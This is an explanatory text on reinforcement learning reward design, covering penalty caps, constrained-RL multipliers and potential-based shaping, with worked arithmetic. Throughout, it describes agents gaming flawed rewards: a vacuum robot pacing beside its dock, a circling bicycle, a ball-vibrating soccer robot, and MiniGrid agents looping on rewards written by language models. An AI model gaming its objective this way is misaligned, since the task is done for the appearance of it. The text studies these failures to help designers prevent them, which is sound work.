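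| x | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Score | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 14 |

If x can reach only 14, the agent gets 8 there and 10 at the limit, so it should stop at the limit. If x can reach 20, the agent gets 14 by going all the way. The break-even point is x = 16, where the extra gain equals the cap.

Clipping therefore limits the total penalty to 6, and the penalty stops growing beyond x = 13. A steeper slope doesn't help. With a slope of 100, the penalty reaches its cap at x = 10.06, and x = 20 still scores 14. The designer has to check that the slope exceeds the gain per unit and that the cap exceeds the most the agent could gain by breaking the limit.

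The second problem may not show up with a weak optimiser. An agent that starts at 0 and moves in small steps stops at 10, even if 20 is within reach, because reaching 20 would mean passing through lower scores. A planner that compares distant options goes to 20. If a disturbance pushes an agent to 14, it also moves outward, since each further unit gains a full point.

A sigmoid penalty has a soft cap and gives similar results. With C = 6 and k = 2, its greatest slope is 3, at the limit. The agent stops early, at about x = 8.9, where the slope of the penalty first reaches 1. Past about x = 11.1, the slope drops below 1 and the score rises again. If x can exceed about 14.3, the agent scores higher by continuing than by stopping at 8.9.

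### What a cap buys

Designers accept these weaknesses because an unbounded penalty can ruin the learning process. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) considers language models that learn to predict how long transit disruptions last. The obvious reward is minus the error, but durations vary so much that a few huge errors can dominate the gradient and make training collapse. The paper's alternatives lie between 0 and 1. One gives 1 if the error e is less than a tolerance δ and 0 otherwise. A graded version gives

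max(0, 1 − (e/δ)^α), with α of at least 1.

With α = 1, this falls in a straight line from 1 for a perfect prediction to 0 at the tolerance, and stays at 0 beyond it.

A cap is more necessary when the penalty gets steeper with distance. In *Neurocontrol for fixed-length trajectories in environments with soft barriers*, Fairbank, Prokhorov and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to steer a simulated car by differentiating the total score of a drive. If the car is penalized for getting close to the edge of the road and a crash ends the drive, the car can reduce its total penalty by crashing early, which they call "deliberate early suicide". To prevent this, they fixed each drive at 240 steps and let the car cross the edge but penalized it for doing so.

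The road was a circle with three units of space on either side of its centre line. For a car at a distance x from the centre line, the cost per step was

max(x/1.5 − 1, 0)⁸.

This is 0 within 1.5 units of the centre, 1 at the edge and 6,561 at twice that distance (x = 6), where the slope is 2,187 times the slope at the edge. The largest gradients therefore came from parts of the drive where the car had already left the road and the important steering decisions were over. Learning also almost stopped, because Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides its steps by a running measure of recent gradient size, and a few enormous gradients made those steps very small.

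None of the ten trials produced a car that could stay on the road. Fairbank and colleagues then replaced the total cost C with 20 tanh(C/20), which hardly changes small costs but levels off at 20. With this change, all ten cars learned to drive around the track and keep to the inside lane.

The capped cost is almost flat far from the road, but in this experiment every drive began on the road, where the slope was intact. On a track with sharper bends, the cap performed worse than limiting the size of the gradient at each step of the backward calculation through the drive. Limiting the gradient doesn't change the cost function, but the learner no longer follows the true gradient of its score.

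### A reward with an adjustable margin

In the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies and tasks for testing learning methods, a single setting determines whether the reward has a step or a slope. The suite's rewards use a function called tolerance, which *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) defines as 1 if a quantity lies within given bounds and 0 otherwise. If the designer sets a margin, the reward instead declines smoothly outside the bounds. Another setting, value_at_margin, sets how large the reward is at a distance of one margin from the bounds.

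Suppose a robot should run at a speed of at least 10. With no margin, a speed of 9.9 earns as little as standing still. With a margin of 10 and a linear decline to zero, a speed of 1 earns 0.1 and a speed of 5 earns 0.5, so even the robot's first slow steps earn some reward.

The designer can choose among several curves, three of which reach zero at the margin and stay there. Four others never reach zero, so they have some slope at any distance, but it may be too small to help. For example, a bell-shaped curve that falls to 0.1 at the margin falls to 0.0001 at twice the margin.

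Keeping every term between 0 and 1 also makes terms easy to combine, because their averages and products stay in that range. The suite runs each test for 1,000 steps, so total scores lie between 0 and 1,000 and researchers can compare them across tasks.

However, multiplying terms can bring a plateau back. *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020) gives a simulated runner called HalfCheetah a graded reward for speed, with a target of 10 and a margin of 10. It multiplies this by a tolerance term for body angle that has no margin, so the term drops straight to zero when the body tips too far. The product is then zero at every speed, and reducing the tilt slightly earns nothing unless it brings the body back within the allowed range.

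### Where to start and end the ramp

A short penalty ramp is hard for a learner to find, while a long one gives little gain for the last bit of precision.

In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off in a simulated tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Their learner controlled the voltages of 19 magnetic coils. For each error, the designer chose a "good" value, where the reward reached 1, and a "bad" value, where it had dropped to 0.1. They note that moving these points should in theory have little effect on which policy is best, but it had a large effect on what the learner found in practice.

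In one task the plasma started close to the desired shape and only had to stay there. Narrowing the ramp from 0.005–0.05 to 0–0.025 cut the average shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres. In a harder task, the learner had to bring two X-points, places where the relevant magnetic field vanishes, together in a "snowflake" pattern:

| Training in the snowflake task | Average X-point error (cm) |
|---|---|
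| Wide ramp | 0.67 |
| Narrow ramp from the start | 1.20 |
| Wide ramp, then more training with the wide ramp | 0.54 |
| Wide ramp, then a narrow ramp | 0.29 |

When the ramp was narrow from the start, the learner typically failed to bring in the second X-point at the right place, so it rarely received the reward for precision. Each average comes from only five runs, and the runs with the narrow ramp varied widely. In the easier task, Tracey and colleagues tried narrowing the ramp gradually, but this didn't perform significantly better than the wide ramp. They suspect that the learner's value estimates couldn't keep up with the changing reward.

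The narrow ramp was more damaging because the combined reward was close to the reward for whichever part of the task was going worst. As long as the X-point was badly placed, improving the rest of the plasma's shape earned almost nothing, even if doing so would have helped the learner place the X-point later.

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) uses the same kind of ramp for another tokamak, with the good point at an error of 0 and the bad point at 8 centimetres. The formula gives a reward of 0.37 at 4 centimetres and about 0.006 at 16. Training episodes end when the error passes 16 centimetres, so the learner spends little time where the reward is nearly flat.

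Designers also have to decide how far before a limit the penalty for breaking it should begin. In the Timed Elastic Band (TEB) planner, which plans short-range motion for mobile robots, the penalty begins a margin ε before the limit. The code (Rösmann, 2016, *penalties.h*) keeps the penalty at zero up to that point and then raises it by 1 for each unit beyond it, so the penalty is already ε at the limit.

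In the x = 10 example, a hinge that starts at 10 − ε and has a slope above 1 makes the agent stop at 10 − ε. The agent gives up ε points and gets some room for error in return. The margin is even more useful if the optimiser squares the penalty, as least-squares methods do. The agent then stops at

x = 10 − ε + 1/(2μ),

so setting ε to 1/(2μ) cancels the overshoot. With μ = 5, a margin of 0.1 brings the agent to exactly 10. This works only if the designer knows how much the agent gains per unit of x.

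### When a goal penalty competes with other terms

CHOMP, a planner for robot arms, starts from a rough trajectory and improves it by gradient descent on an objective that penalizes jerky or long movements and closeness to obstacles. In *Manipulation Planning with Goal Sets Using Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Dragan, Ratliff and Srinivasa wanted CHOMP to choose freely among many acceptable final positions, such as all the ways of grasping a bottle. They found that a penalty on distance from this set of goals, though seemingly simple, "tends to fight with the objective", especially the obstacle term. They had difficulty tuning the penalty so that the planner converged fast enough, or at all.

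The movement cost alone is enough to show the conflict. For a straight movement of length D in one unit of time, it comes to wD²/2, where w is its weight. Without a goal term, the arm does best to stand still. If the goal is at distance G and the planner adds a quadratic penalty μ(G − D)², the total cost is lowest at

D = 2μG/(w + 2μ).

The arm always stops short of the goal, by about 5 per cent even if μ is ten times w. A larger μ closes the gap but makes the goal term dominate the gradient, so the arm may have to move through areas with an obstacle cost to satisfy it. A penalty proportional to the distance would bring the arm exactly to the goal for μ above wG, but the designer would need a different weight for each distance.

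Dragan and colleagues replaced the penalty with a constraint on the goal. In each round, CHOMP takes an ordinary gradient step, moves the arm's final position back onto the set of goals, and spreads this correction along the trajectory, so that the midpoint moves half as far as the end. The designer no longer has to weigh the goal against the obstacles. The new planner did better than the single-goal version in most of their scenarios, though it could still converge to a trajectory that missed the goal set.

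### Letting the slope adjust itself

A designer who doesn't know how steep a penalty has to be can let the learner find out. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward and a separate cost, such as 1 for each step in a danger zone. The designer sets a limit d on the expected total cost, J. The limit applies to the average, so single runs may exceed it. The learner maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, and after each batch of runs it updates the multiplier λ:

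λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − d)).

Here η is a learning rate. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and the penalty gets steeper. When the cost drops below the limit, λ falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price for breaking the constraint.

*Lagrangian Methods*, from the software library SafePO, gives an example with a cost limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. Under the formula above, an average cost of 50 would raise λ by 0.035 × 25, or about 0.88. The library also divides the combined learning signal by 1 + λ to keep the signal from growing as the penalty gets steeper.

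#### Why the multiplier overshoots

In the x = 10 example, the right multiplier is 1. Suppose x changes at the rate 1 − λ, the slope of the agent's score, while λ changes at the rate η(x − 10). Then the acceleration of x is −η(x − 10), so x moves like a weight on a frictionless spring. With η = 0.1, an agent that starts at x = 8 with λ = 1 swings from 8 to 12 and back about every 20 units of time and never settles. At x = 12 it is furthest over the limit, but λ has only risen back to 1.

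Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the overshoot using control engineering. The usual update responds to the accumulated violation, so it reacts late and keeps pushing for too long. They added terms for the current violation and its rate of change. In the example, adding p(x − 10) to the multiplier adds −p times the velocity of x to the acceleration of x. This acts as friction and lets the agent settle at 10.

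*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances. It treats the earlier methods as special cases and reports less oscillation than they produce, though only in simulation.

CSPO, the method from Belouadah and colleagues, adds a quadratic penalty that applies only while the agent is over the limit. A quadratic penalty usually lets the agent overshoot, but combining it with a multiplier can prevent this. In the x = 10 example, the agent stops at 10 + (1 − λ)/(2μ), so the overshoot disappears as λ approaches 1, without needing a large μ. CSPO also divides the penalty by the squared slope of the constraint, so it corrects strongly where the cost changes slowly with the policy and cautiously where a small policy change could take the learner far past the limit.

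On their nine tasks, a standard learner with the plain multiplier exceeded the cost limit in four, though only slightly in three of those. CSPO stayed below the limit in all nine. In the PointGoal task, the PID multiplier, which builds on the work of Stooke and colleagues, came close to the limit but earned a return of only 6.4, against 21.8 for the plain multiplier and 23.8 for CSPO. In HalfCheetah, however, another method that stayed within the limit scored 2,871, against 2,008 for CSPO. Belouadah and colleagues caution that CSPO needs accurate gradients of the cost, and that these may be noisy if the cost is sparse or changes abruptly. A cost that is 1 inside a danger zone and 0 outside is still a step, whatever multiplier the learner applies.

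Researchers disagree somewhat about what causes the instability. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* says the combined score has many hills and valleys, so the policy may settle on the wrong hill for the current multiplier. The spring example shows that delay alone can cause oscillation, but it has no hills, so it can't rule out this additional cause.

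#### Limits on the multiplier

Many methods also set an upper bound on λ, which limits the slope of the penalty, but the total penalty can still grow with the cost. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chose the bound for each task by testing fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and taking the largest that kept the average return above 75 per cent of the return without any penalty. The bound was 1 in a simple grid task called DarkRoom, 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant, so copying it from one task to another could put it off by a factor of thirty. During use, the average multiplier peaked at a quarter to a half of its bound, within the first three episodes in most tasks, and then declined slowly.

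A single multiplier weights the penalty equally across the whole task, even though some states may be far more dangerous than others. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set a separate multiplier for each state. This can make oscillation worse, partly because the network generalises from dangerous states to safe ones nearby and penalises those too, so the paper adds a stabilising term to the multiplier's training.

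### Soft deadlines

A planner can also grade how well a plan achieves a goal. *Utility-Directed Planning* (Williamson and Hanks, 1994) presents PYRRHUS, a planner for goals with soft deadlines. PYRRHUS multiplies each goal's value by a function of time that is 1 until the deadline and decreases afterwards. It then adds a term that falls as the plan uses more resources.

Suppose a delivery is worth 10 points if it arrives within 60 minutes, and its value then falls in a straight line to zero at 90 minutes. Arriving at 75 minutes is worth 5 points, before subtracting the cost of fuel. The slope gives the planner a reason to hurry even when the delivery is already late, unlike the drivers in Ermon and colleagues' road example, who had no such reason once their utility had reached zero.

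The graded value also helps PYRRHUS search. A partial plan that takes 78 minutes can earn at most 4 points, because adding steps can only delay it and use more resources. If the planner has already found a complete plan worth 5 points, it can discard the partial plan without finishing it. In a simulated transportation domain, Williamson and Hanks found that some utility functions made finding the best plan much easier than finding any plan that met a strict goal, while others made it harder.

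## How can a reward for progress lead an agent away from the goal?

A designer can reward the agent for every step closer to the goal instead of grading a penalty. The agent then gets feedback from its first move, however far away the goal is. But if steps away carry no penalty, the agent can earn the same bonus repeatedly by moving back and forth.

The vacuum cleaner again starts ten cells from its dock, with γ = 0.99. Each move toward the dock earns 1 point and each move away earns 0. Reaching the dock earns 1 extra point and ends the run.

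| Plan | Return |
|---|---|
| Drive straight to the dock | 10.5 |
| Pace between d = 10 and d = 9 for ever | 50.3 |
| Drive to d = 1, then pace between d = 1 and d = 2 for ever | 54.1 |

The straight drive earns ten bonuses and the reward for docking:

(1 − 0.99¹⁰)/0.01 + 0.99⁹ ≈ 10.5.

Pacing from the start earns a point on every other move:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3.

The plan that earns the most reward takes the robot to the cell beside the dock and keeps it there. Its first nine moves look exactly like those of a robot that has learned to dock.

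A bigger reward for docking can fix this, but how big it must be depends on the discount factor. Docking becomes the best choice only if its reward is more than about 49 points when γ = 0.99, or about 499 when γ = 0.999.

A longer planning horizon, which solved the problem of the plateau in front of the step at d = 2, makes matters worse here. Suppose the robot plans afresh after every move. With a horizon of one or two moves, it drives to the dock and stops. With a horizon of three, it reaches the cell beside the dock and compares two plans. Docking at once scores 2. Backing away, returning and then docking scores 0.99 + 2 × 0.98, or about 2.95, so the robot backs away. Two moves later it is beside the dock again and backs away for the same reason, so it never docks, even though its plan always ends at the dock.

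### Why a one-sided bonus pays for going in circles

The corridor is a case of a general rule. Let Φ be a potential, a number for each state that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal. In the corridor, Φ could be −d. The one-sided bonus for a move from state s to state s′ is

max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)).

If the agent goes around a cycle and returns to its starting state, Φ returns to its starting value, so its rises and falls add up to zero. The agent gets a bonus for each rise but no penalty for the falls. Any cycle in which Φ varies therefore gives a positive total bonus, equal to the sum of the rises. Discounting shrinks this total but can't make it negative, because no individual bonus is negative.

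If a cycle of n moves gives the agent B points, repeating it forever yields a total discounted reward of roughly B/(n(1 − γ)). For pacing in the corridor, this is 1/(2 × 0.01), or 50. As in Matignon and colleagues' analysis of binary rewards, the designer has to compare the reward for reaching the goal with everything the agent could collect by staying away from it.

In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives a simple test for problems without discounting: the added rewards should sum to zero around every cycle. Subtracting 1 point for each step away from the dock would pass this test. Potential-based shaping extends the idea to discounted rewards.

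In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox explains the same mistake with a gridworld. The designer wants the agent to reach a goal as quickly as possible and gives it 1 point for each action that moves it toward the goal. The return is then the number of such actions, so the agent's task is to take as many of them as it can. A reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal avoids this problem, because the return is minus the time taken.

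Knox also considers giving no reward for actions toward the goal and a penalty of 1 point for all others. The agent can no longer gain points by circling, but the reward now depends on the designer knowing the right way to go. Suppose the vacuum cleaner gets no penalty for standing still and loses 1 point for each move that increases its straight-line distance from the dock. If a sofa blocks the way and the route around it begins with two such moves, the robot would lose 2 points on the trip and gain only 1 by docking, so it stays where it is.

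### The bicycle and the soccer player

The best-known example of circling involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used a version of SARSA to teach an agent to balance and then ride to a goal. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the goal was 1,000 metres away, and one neural network kept the bicycle upright while another steered.

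Accounts of the failure differ on what the added reward was for. In Parr's version, the agent gets a bonus for as long as it stays balanced. Turning toward the goal might make it fall, so it may do best to ride in circles. In another common version, the agent gets a bonus for riding toward the goal and no penalty for riding away.

The second version works like the corridor. If the goal is far off, riding in a circle of radius r brings the bicycle 2r metres closer and then takes it 2r metres back over 2πr metres, so circling earns about a third as much reward per metre as riding straight. But the straight ride stops earning reward for progress after 1,000 metres. Without discounting, and ignoring any reward for arrival, the circling bicycle has earned more in total after about 3.1 kilometres.

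Penalizing movement away from the goal removes the gain from riding the bicycle in circles if the bonus is for progress, but if the bonus is for balancing, the agent still receives it at every moment of the circle.

Parr's other example is a robot soccer player. Its designer wants it to score goals and adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot learns to "vibrate", touching the ball continually without trying to score. If the potential is 1 when the robot is touching the ball and 0 when it isn't, this reward is another one-sided bonus, because the robot gains a point for each new contact and loses nothing when contact ends.

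Even a small bonus can keep a robot from pursuing the goal. Suppose a goal is worth 1 point and ends play, and each new contact with the ball is worth only 0.01. With γ = 0.99, a robot that makes contact on every other move forever earns a discounted total of about 0.5. If scoring takes more than about 69 moves, the goal's discounted value is lower than this total, so the robot does better to keep touching the ball. Parr suggests that scaling the rewards carefully might solve such problems but calls it tricky in practice.

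In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) trace several well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to added rewards that are not differences in a potential. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any such reward may lead to suboptimal policies. It may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check that task.

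### Rewards for driving

Published work on self-driving cars suggests that designers often skip this check. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They judged that 13 of the papers rewarded particular ways of driving as well as good outcomes. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, pass other vehicles or avoid changing lanes. These behaviours usually help, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

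Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail, usually by writing to their authors. Eight of the ten included shaping, but none of those eight described the shaping separately from the true reward or discussed whether it could change the best policy.

Knox and colleagues compared a hypothetical car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate both returns. In seven of those nine, the reward function gave a higher return to the car that crashed.

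In an example from Knox's lecture, a car gets 1 point for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 point when it crashes. It ends with 3 points, more than the 0 it would get by staying parked. One of the seven reward functions, from Min and colleagues, gives up to 1 point per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset a crash.

Penalizing movement away from the goal wouldn't solve this problem. The reward used by the makers of CARLA, a driving simulator, includes the change in distance along the shortest route, so a car that turns back loses the points it gained. This reward is still among the seven, because a car that crashes doesn't turn back and so keeps the points for the distance it covered.

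The other two reward functions gave a parked car a higher score than a car certain to crash, but they still allowed a lot of risk. One of them, from Isele and colleagues, gives 1 for getting through an intersection and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each step. Ignoring the step penalty, a car that crashes once in every eleven attempts gets the same average reward as one that doesn't drive.

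Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for all nine functions and compared it with American crash statistics. Even under the strictest function, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do would earn more reward by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine came from a paper about a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say readers shouldn't judge that one by the standards of real roads.

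A designer might defend a lenient penalty for crashing by arguing that a realistic one would teach an untrained agent never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest either starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well or raising the lenient penalty to its true value as the car improves.

They found no car in these papers that drove in circles forever. They suspect that the designers would have noticed such obvious failures and changed the reward. The eight teams that described how they designed their rewards had all used trial and error. Trial and error can remove failures that are easy to see in test runs, but it protects less against a badly ranked outcome that a trained car rarely reaches.

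### How experts write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched people design rewards. They recruited 30 participants who had used or studied reinforcement learning. The participants came from four American research universities, and 17 were PhD students. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty.

The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. Eating removes hunger for one step, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

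Any of the available algorithms could learn from a plain reward for not being hungry, but 97 per cent of the participants added something else to the reward. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each participant's final reward. They found that 83 per cent of the rewards led to the intended behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent did when they were in opposite corners.

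One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it a reward of 1. Being both hungry and thirsty was worst, at −1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

An agent that stays at the water collects about 0.3 at nearly every step, or roughly 60 points over the whole run, even though the reward values seem to rank the situations sensibly. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has about a 61 per cent chance of becoming thirsty before its first bite. It then loses a point for each step back to the water. The bonus for not being thirsty was meant to encourage drinking as a step toward eating, but it made staying at the water more rewarding than going to eat.

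Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants ranked situations in this way, while only about 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant who mentioned this warned that the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food."

Booth and colleagues also asked whether designers fit their rewards too closely to one learning set-up. In a separate computer experiment, they ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well Q-learning agents trained on them avoided hunger. The ranking with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 had almost no correlation with the ranking with γ = 0.8 (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). The corridor shows one way the discount factor can matter, since the robot with the one-sided bonus docks if γ is below about 0.78 and paces if it is higher.

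Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layout. Of these, 15 had rejected a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of the 15 abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031. However, a reward counted as clearly better if it scored 20,000 higher over 5,000 training runs, which is only four extra steps without hunger per run. The test also used standard versions of the algorithms instead of the participants' own. The finding that about half of the rewards had the wrong best policy is firmer, because it doesn't depend on how well any algorithm learns. Both results come from a single gridworld.

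### Rewards written by language models

Researchers now ask language models to write reward functions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly in MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworlds where agents find keys, open doors and reach goals. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a description of each task and wrote a reward function in Python. A reinforcement learner then trained on that function for 3,000 episodes.

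In the DoorKey-8×8 task, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "reward flooding".

The arithmetic is the same as in the corridor, even though the bonus is small. An agent that alternates between stepping forward and turning earns 0.02 on every other move. With the discount factor used in these experiments, γ = 0.99, doing this forever is worth about 1 point. An agent that walks around a larger loop turns less often and earns more than that, so looping is worth more than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, even if the goal is one move away.

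In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the reward can also depend on what has happened earlier in an episode, so a bonus can be limited to once per episode. This stops the flooding, but a single bonus can still change which plan is best. Suppose a goal worth 1 point is ten moves away, and the agent can get 0.2 by picking up a key that it doesn't need. Going straight to the goal is worth 0.91 after discounting. A detour that adds ten moves lowers the value of the goal to 0.83 but adds at least 0.16 for the key, so the agent takes the detour.

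The other common fault was code that misread the environment, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. A few functions may have offered bonuses too small to guide the learner. To correct these faults, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on each function in a short 500-episode run and sent the results back to the language model with a diagnosis. The model could revise its function up to three times. One automatic warning appeared if the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time.

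The table gives the average success rates over ten runs, in per cent:

| Task | No added reward | Model's first attempt | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Added rewards helped most where the agent almost never succeeded without them. In LavaGap and FourRooms, where it already had some success, every kind of added reward lowered the average. The success rates of the first attempts also varied widely in DoorKey-8×8, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Further tests suggested that most of this variation came from differences among the reward functions the model wrote.

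It is less clear that the diagnosis caused the improvement. When the model received only the numerical results and a request to do better, success in KeyCorridor was 11.5 per cent. When it also received a general list of common mistakes, but no diagnosis of its own function, success rose to 70.7 per cent. With the full diagnosis, it was 86.7 per cent, but with ten runs Wang and colleagues couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the last increase.

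Three language models then received the list of mistakes and a complete description of the environment before their first attempt. In KeyCorridor, Claude Opus 5 started at 84.2 per cent and reached 99.9 after revision, while Haiku fell from 52.1 to 46.5. None of the six comparisons, two tasks for each model, was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the benefit may therefore come from warning the model about repeated bonuses and similar mistakes before it writes anything.

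The automatic warning also had faults. In a small test with three runs per version, removing it raised success in KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 per cent. Simulated running tasks such as HalfCheetah have no finish line, so the recorded success rate was always zero even though the reward was high. The warning therefore appeared in every round, and the language model responded by removing parts of the reward that had been helping the runner.

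## How does potential-based shaping give direction without changing what is optimal?

A one-sided bonus for progress makes pacing profitable because the robot loses nothing when it backs away from the dock. Ng and colleagues remove this profit by making the added reward the discounted change in a potential:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Suppose the vacuum cleaner again starts ten cells from its dock, with γ = 0.99, and docking earns 1 point and ends the run. Let the potential be Φ = −d, which rises toward the dock and is zero there. At d = 10, the shaping reward for one step is:

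- 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09 for a step closer
- 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.10 for standing still
- 0.99 × (−11) + 10 = −0.89 for a step away

The robot therefore has a direction from its first move. If it steps closer and then back, the second step gives −0.90, so the two steps are worth 1.09 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 0.199. Standing still for two steps is also worth 0.199 (0.10 + 0.99 × 0.10), so the robot no longer gains anything by pacing back and forth instead.

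### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the task reward is and however the world responds to the agent's actions. The proof adds up the shaping rewards over a run. For three steps from s₀ to s₃, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So does γ²Φ(s₂). For a run of T steps, only the first and last potentials remain:

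γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

In an endless run, γ^T shrinks to zero, so if Φ is bounded, the total shaping reward approaches −Φ(first state). The agent doesn't choose its first state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and can't change which policy is best.

The table gives the totals for the corridor. With the one-sided bonus, the first three plans had returns of 10.5, 50.3 and 54.1.

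| Plan from d = 10 | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the dock | 0.91 | 10 | 10.91 |
| Pace between d = 10 and d = 9 for ever | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Drive to d = 1, then pace for ever | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A cycle can earn some shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by going around one. For example, standing still collects 0.10 at every step, which adds up to 10 points. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns against the common statement that a cycle earns no shaping reward.

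If γ = 1, the proof needs extra conditions because discounting no longer shrinks the last potential toward zero. For this case, Ng and colleagues assume that every policy eventually reaches a final state where rewards stop, and that Φ is zero there.

The name "potential" comes from physics, where gravitational potential depends on height. A hiker who returns to the starting point has gained no height, whatever the route. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes the comparison exact by treating states as points on a graph and possible moves as the links between them. In this framework, the shaping reward F is a discrete, discounted gradient of the potential Φ.

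### Why other bonuses are not always safe

The converse of the theorem is that any added reward that is not a difference in a potential will change the best policy in some task. Suppose two courses of action from the same state collect 50 and 10 points of added reward. If the second earns 1 point more of the task reward, the added reward still makes the first the better choice overall. An added reward is safe for every task only if it gives every endless course of events from a given state the same total. Jenner and colleagues prove that any reward with this property is a difference in some bounded potential.

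Ng and colleagues' version of the converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the world works. Jenner and colleagues show that it still holds if the designer knows which moves are possible, as long as, whenever one state can lead to two different next states, one action can lead to the first and a different action can lead to the second. The corridor satisfies this condition because one action takes the robot closer and another takes it away.

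A map of the corridor therefore doesn't give the designer more bonuses that are safe for every task. To justify any other bonus, the designer also has to know something about the task reward.

### What shaping does to the values

Shaping changes the value of every state, but by an amount that doesn't depend on the action. Let Q be the best achievable value of an action in the original problem. It satisfies

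Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where E stands for the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next actions. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

If Q gives the optimal action values in the original problem, then Q − Φ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for the shaped problem. With discounting, that equation has only one bounded solution, so the optimal value of each action in the shaped problem is its original value minus Φ(s). Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from every action in a state, and the best action is still the best.

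Shaping likewise lowers the value of any fixed policy by Φ(s) in each state s, so it preserves the ranking of policies from a given start state. A policy worth 0.05 less than the best one is still worth 0.05 less after shaping, which is useful because practical learners rarely find the exact optimum.

If Φ is the optimal value function V, the shaped value of every state is zero. In the corridor, V is 0.99^(d−1) before docking and zero afterwards. A step closer earns zero, because the discounted value of the next cell equals the value of the current one. At d = 10, standing still earns −0.009 and a step away earns −0.018. The step onto the dock also earns zero, because the robot gains 1 point of task reward and loses a potential of 1. A planner that looks only one step ahead therefore acts optimally from anywhere.

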